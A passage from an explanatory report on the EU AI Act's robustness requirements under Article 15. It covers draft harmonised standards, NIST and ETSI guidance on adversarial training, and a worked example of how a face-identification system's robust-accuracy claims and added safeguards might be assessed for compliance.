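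The draft has no legal effect yet. CEN and CENELEC opened it to comment in May 2026, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, accepted comments until 15 July. The listed publication date is 12 January 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards with a positive result at this stage could skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. Known problems might therefore remain in the first edition.

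In October 2025, the quality-management standard EN 18286 was about to enter the same comment stage as prEN 18282. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. If prEN 18282 also takes about a year, providers will have it as a harmonised standard roughly seven months before the first Article 15 deadline. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness about how the organisations develop these standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Openness matters because a standard may determine in practice what "appropriate" means.

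### Guidance from NIST and ETSI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names adversarial training as one of the main defences against adversarial examples in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, updated in 2025. It lists the method alongside formal verification and randomised smoothing, which combines a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of an input. NIST also warns that adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance.

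ETSI, another European standards organisation, has published baseline security requirements for AI as EN 304 223. Organisations that adopt the standard must design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks and test those systems before release. Like Article 15, the standard specifies the required result but not the training method.

### An example: a face-identification system

Suppose a company sells a system that compares faces on camera with a watchlist. The company trains the network adversarially and reports 94% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy close to the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% doesn't show that the system is good, because matching faces is too different from classifying CIFAR-10 images.

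The report shows that the company tested the network against strong attacks within a stated limit. It also shows that an attacker with full knowledge of the network can make it fail on at least 30% of the test images, counting those it gets wrong without an attack. This evidence is useful to an assessor but leaves several questions open.

Overall robust accuracy doesn't show who can be misidentified. If 100 of 1,000 test images show people on the watchlist, a robust accuracy of 70% means 300 failures. Those failures could include all 100 people on the watchlist, who could then evade the system, or none of them. The company needs to report separate error rates for people on the watchlist and for everyone else, and check whether these rates differ between groups of people.

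The result also covers only changes to pixel values. Someone walking past a camera cannot adjust each pixel but can wear glasses, make-up or a mask. Changes slightly above the tested ε may do much more damage, as they did to Mądry's digit classifier. The result does not cover tampering with the training data, theft of face images from the system, or accidental problems such as poor lighting. It may also no longer hold after the company updates the network.

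Other measures could count towards compliance under each of Article 15's five headings:

| Aim | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Train on attacks, or secure the link between the camera and the network |
| Detect | Look for masks, altered images and unusual patterns of attempts |
| Respond | Send suspicious matches to a person before anyone acts on them |
| Resolve | Find out how an attack worked, then correct the system and retest it |
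| Control | Restrict what a match can trigger, and keep a backup means of identification |

Detection and human checks can work better than adversarial training. Suppose an ordinarily trained network has 99% clean accuracy and no resistance to attacks at this ε, but the checks stop 80% of them. Attacks then succeed 20% of the time, compared with 30% for the adversarially trained network without the checks. On 10,000 ordinary images, the first network makes 100 errors and the second makes 600. This comparison holds only if the checks still stop 80% of attacks when the attacker knows about them, so the company has to test them against attackers who adapt. It could also combine the checks with adversarial training, if the extra protection justified the additional errors on ordinary images.

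Until a harmonised standard covers these requirements, the company cannot certify a biometric system itself. Article 43 of the Act requires it to involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess compliance. There is no legal minimum for robust accuracy, so that body would have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the system's purpose. The same 70% robust accuracy might be acceptable for sorting a private photo archive, where a person reviews every match, but not for controlling entry to a laboratory.
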